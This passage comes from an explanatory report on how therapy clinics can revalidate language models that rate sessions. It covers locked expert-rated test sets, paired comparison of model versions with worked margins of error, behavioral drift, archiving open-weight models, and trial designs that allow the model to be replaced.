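The most direct remedy is to have experts rate a set of sessions once, avoid using those sessions to write prompts, and test every new model release on them before adopting it. The experts' time is the main expense, and the clinic pays for most of it only once. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate for software that depends on language models that blocks any update that fails set standards. A therapy clinic could require a minimum level of agreement with its supervisors and set separate limits on average bias and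 missed disclosures of risk.

A clinic that uses a hosted model should also rerun the set on a schedule, because the provider may change the model without announcing it. It should save the exact version name, date, prompt and settings with every result. Researchers often omit these details. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomised trials they examined specified a version or an equivalent detail in the title or abstract.

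A locked set can become a weaker test over time. If the clinic tries ten prompts on it for each release and keeps the best, it is using the set for tuning. The set can also stop resembling the clinic's work, for example after a move from in-person sessions to video. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as a permanent set. Experts must rate the fresh cases, so each revalidation takes more of their time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that older kinds of clinical prediction model also need revalidation, because their performance can degrade if nobody rechecks them.

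The experts' mistakes are harder to deal with. If supervisors misapply a rule, as those in the study by Pillai and colleagues probably did for social skills training, a newer model that followed the rule would agree with them less and could fail the test even though it was correct. A blind adjudicator should therefore review some of the disagreements.

### Comparing two versions on the same sessions

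Running the old and new versions on the same sessions gives a more precise comparison than testing them on different ones. Suppose experts have judged whether each of 200 sessions meets a standard. The old version agrees with them on 160 and the new one on 170, an improvement of 5 percentage points. If the two results came from separate sets of 200, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

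On the same 200 sessions, the clinic can count the changes. Suppose the new version corrects 16 of the old version's errors and makes 6 new ones. The margin is then:

margin = 1.96 × √(16 + 6 − (16 − 6)² / 200) / 200

That is about 4.5 points, so the improvement is probably real. The clinic can also read the six sessions that got worse and see whether they have something in common.

This method can save expert time on unrated sessions too. When two versions give a session the same yes-or-no label, they are either both right or both wrong, so that session does not affect the difference in their accuracy. If the versions differ on 110 of 1,000 sessions, experts need to rate only those 110, or a random sample of them, to find out which version is more accurate. They will not learn how accurate either version is, because they will not see the sessions that both got wrong.

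*RADE* calls the share of cases on which two versions differ "behavioral drift". A clinic should compare this share with how often repeated runs of one version differ. In the study by Pillai and colleagues, about 10% of labels changed at least once in three runs. When a yes-or-no label changes, the three runs split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. Two runs therefore differed on about 6.6% of labels on average. If a new version differed from the old one on 7% of labels, nearly all of that could be ordinary variation between runs.

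The drift figure also doesn't capture changes that leave the label the same. Two versions of a model could both label a session as containing a disclosure of risk but summarise what the client said differently, so experts still have to check the summaries.

When a full rerun would cost too much, Iacono suggests rerunning a small set of the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult items and scores near a threshold. This can reveal a serious problem quickly, but it cannot give an overall accuracy rate because the cases are harder than usual. Nobody has yet shown that such a subset predicts the result of a full rerun.

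### Keeping the old model

Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for work that others must be able to repeat, and archiving the model's files alongside the paper. A clinic that does the same can keep using the version its experts checked, but it also has to keep the same transcription software, prompt and settings.

An archived model is useful even after a clinic moves to a newer one, because both can rate new sessions. Suppose the clinic changes models in June and its therapists' average score rises by 6 points. Running the old model on some later sessions would show whether the therapists had improved or the new model was more lenient. If the old model were proprietary and had been retired, the clinic would have only the scores it had already saved.

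An archived model never improves, so a clinic that keeps using one for five years also keeps its errors while better models become available. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best proprietary ones. Archiving a model is useful for preserving a comparison, but it doesn't justify avoiding upgrades.

### Trials in which the model can change

A locked set shows whether a model agrees with experts, but a trial is needed to show whether using the model helps therapists or clients. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that the model can be replaced. For example, a trial could evaluate giving therapists weekly written feedback from any model that passes a fixed test. The researchers would write the test and the rule for replacing the model into the protocol before recruiting anyone.

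Therapists with and without feedback would need to take part over the same period. If researchers instead compared therapists before and after a new model became available, they could mistake improvement from ordinary experience for an effect of the model.

The result would apply to the practice of giving such feedback and could still hold after any one model is replaced, but the estimate for each version would be less precise. Suppose the margin of error for the effect of feedback is 4 points across the whole trial, and the model changes halfway through. The margin would be about 5.7 points for each version and 8 points for the difference between them. The trial could show that feedback helped on average without detecting that the second model's feedback did nothing. Therapists might also carry over what they learned from the first model, which would make the second look better than it was.
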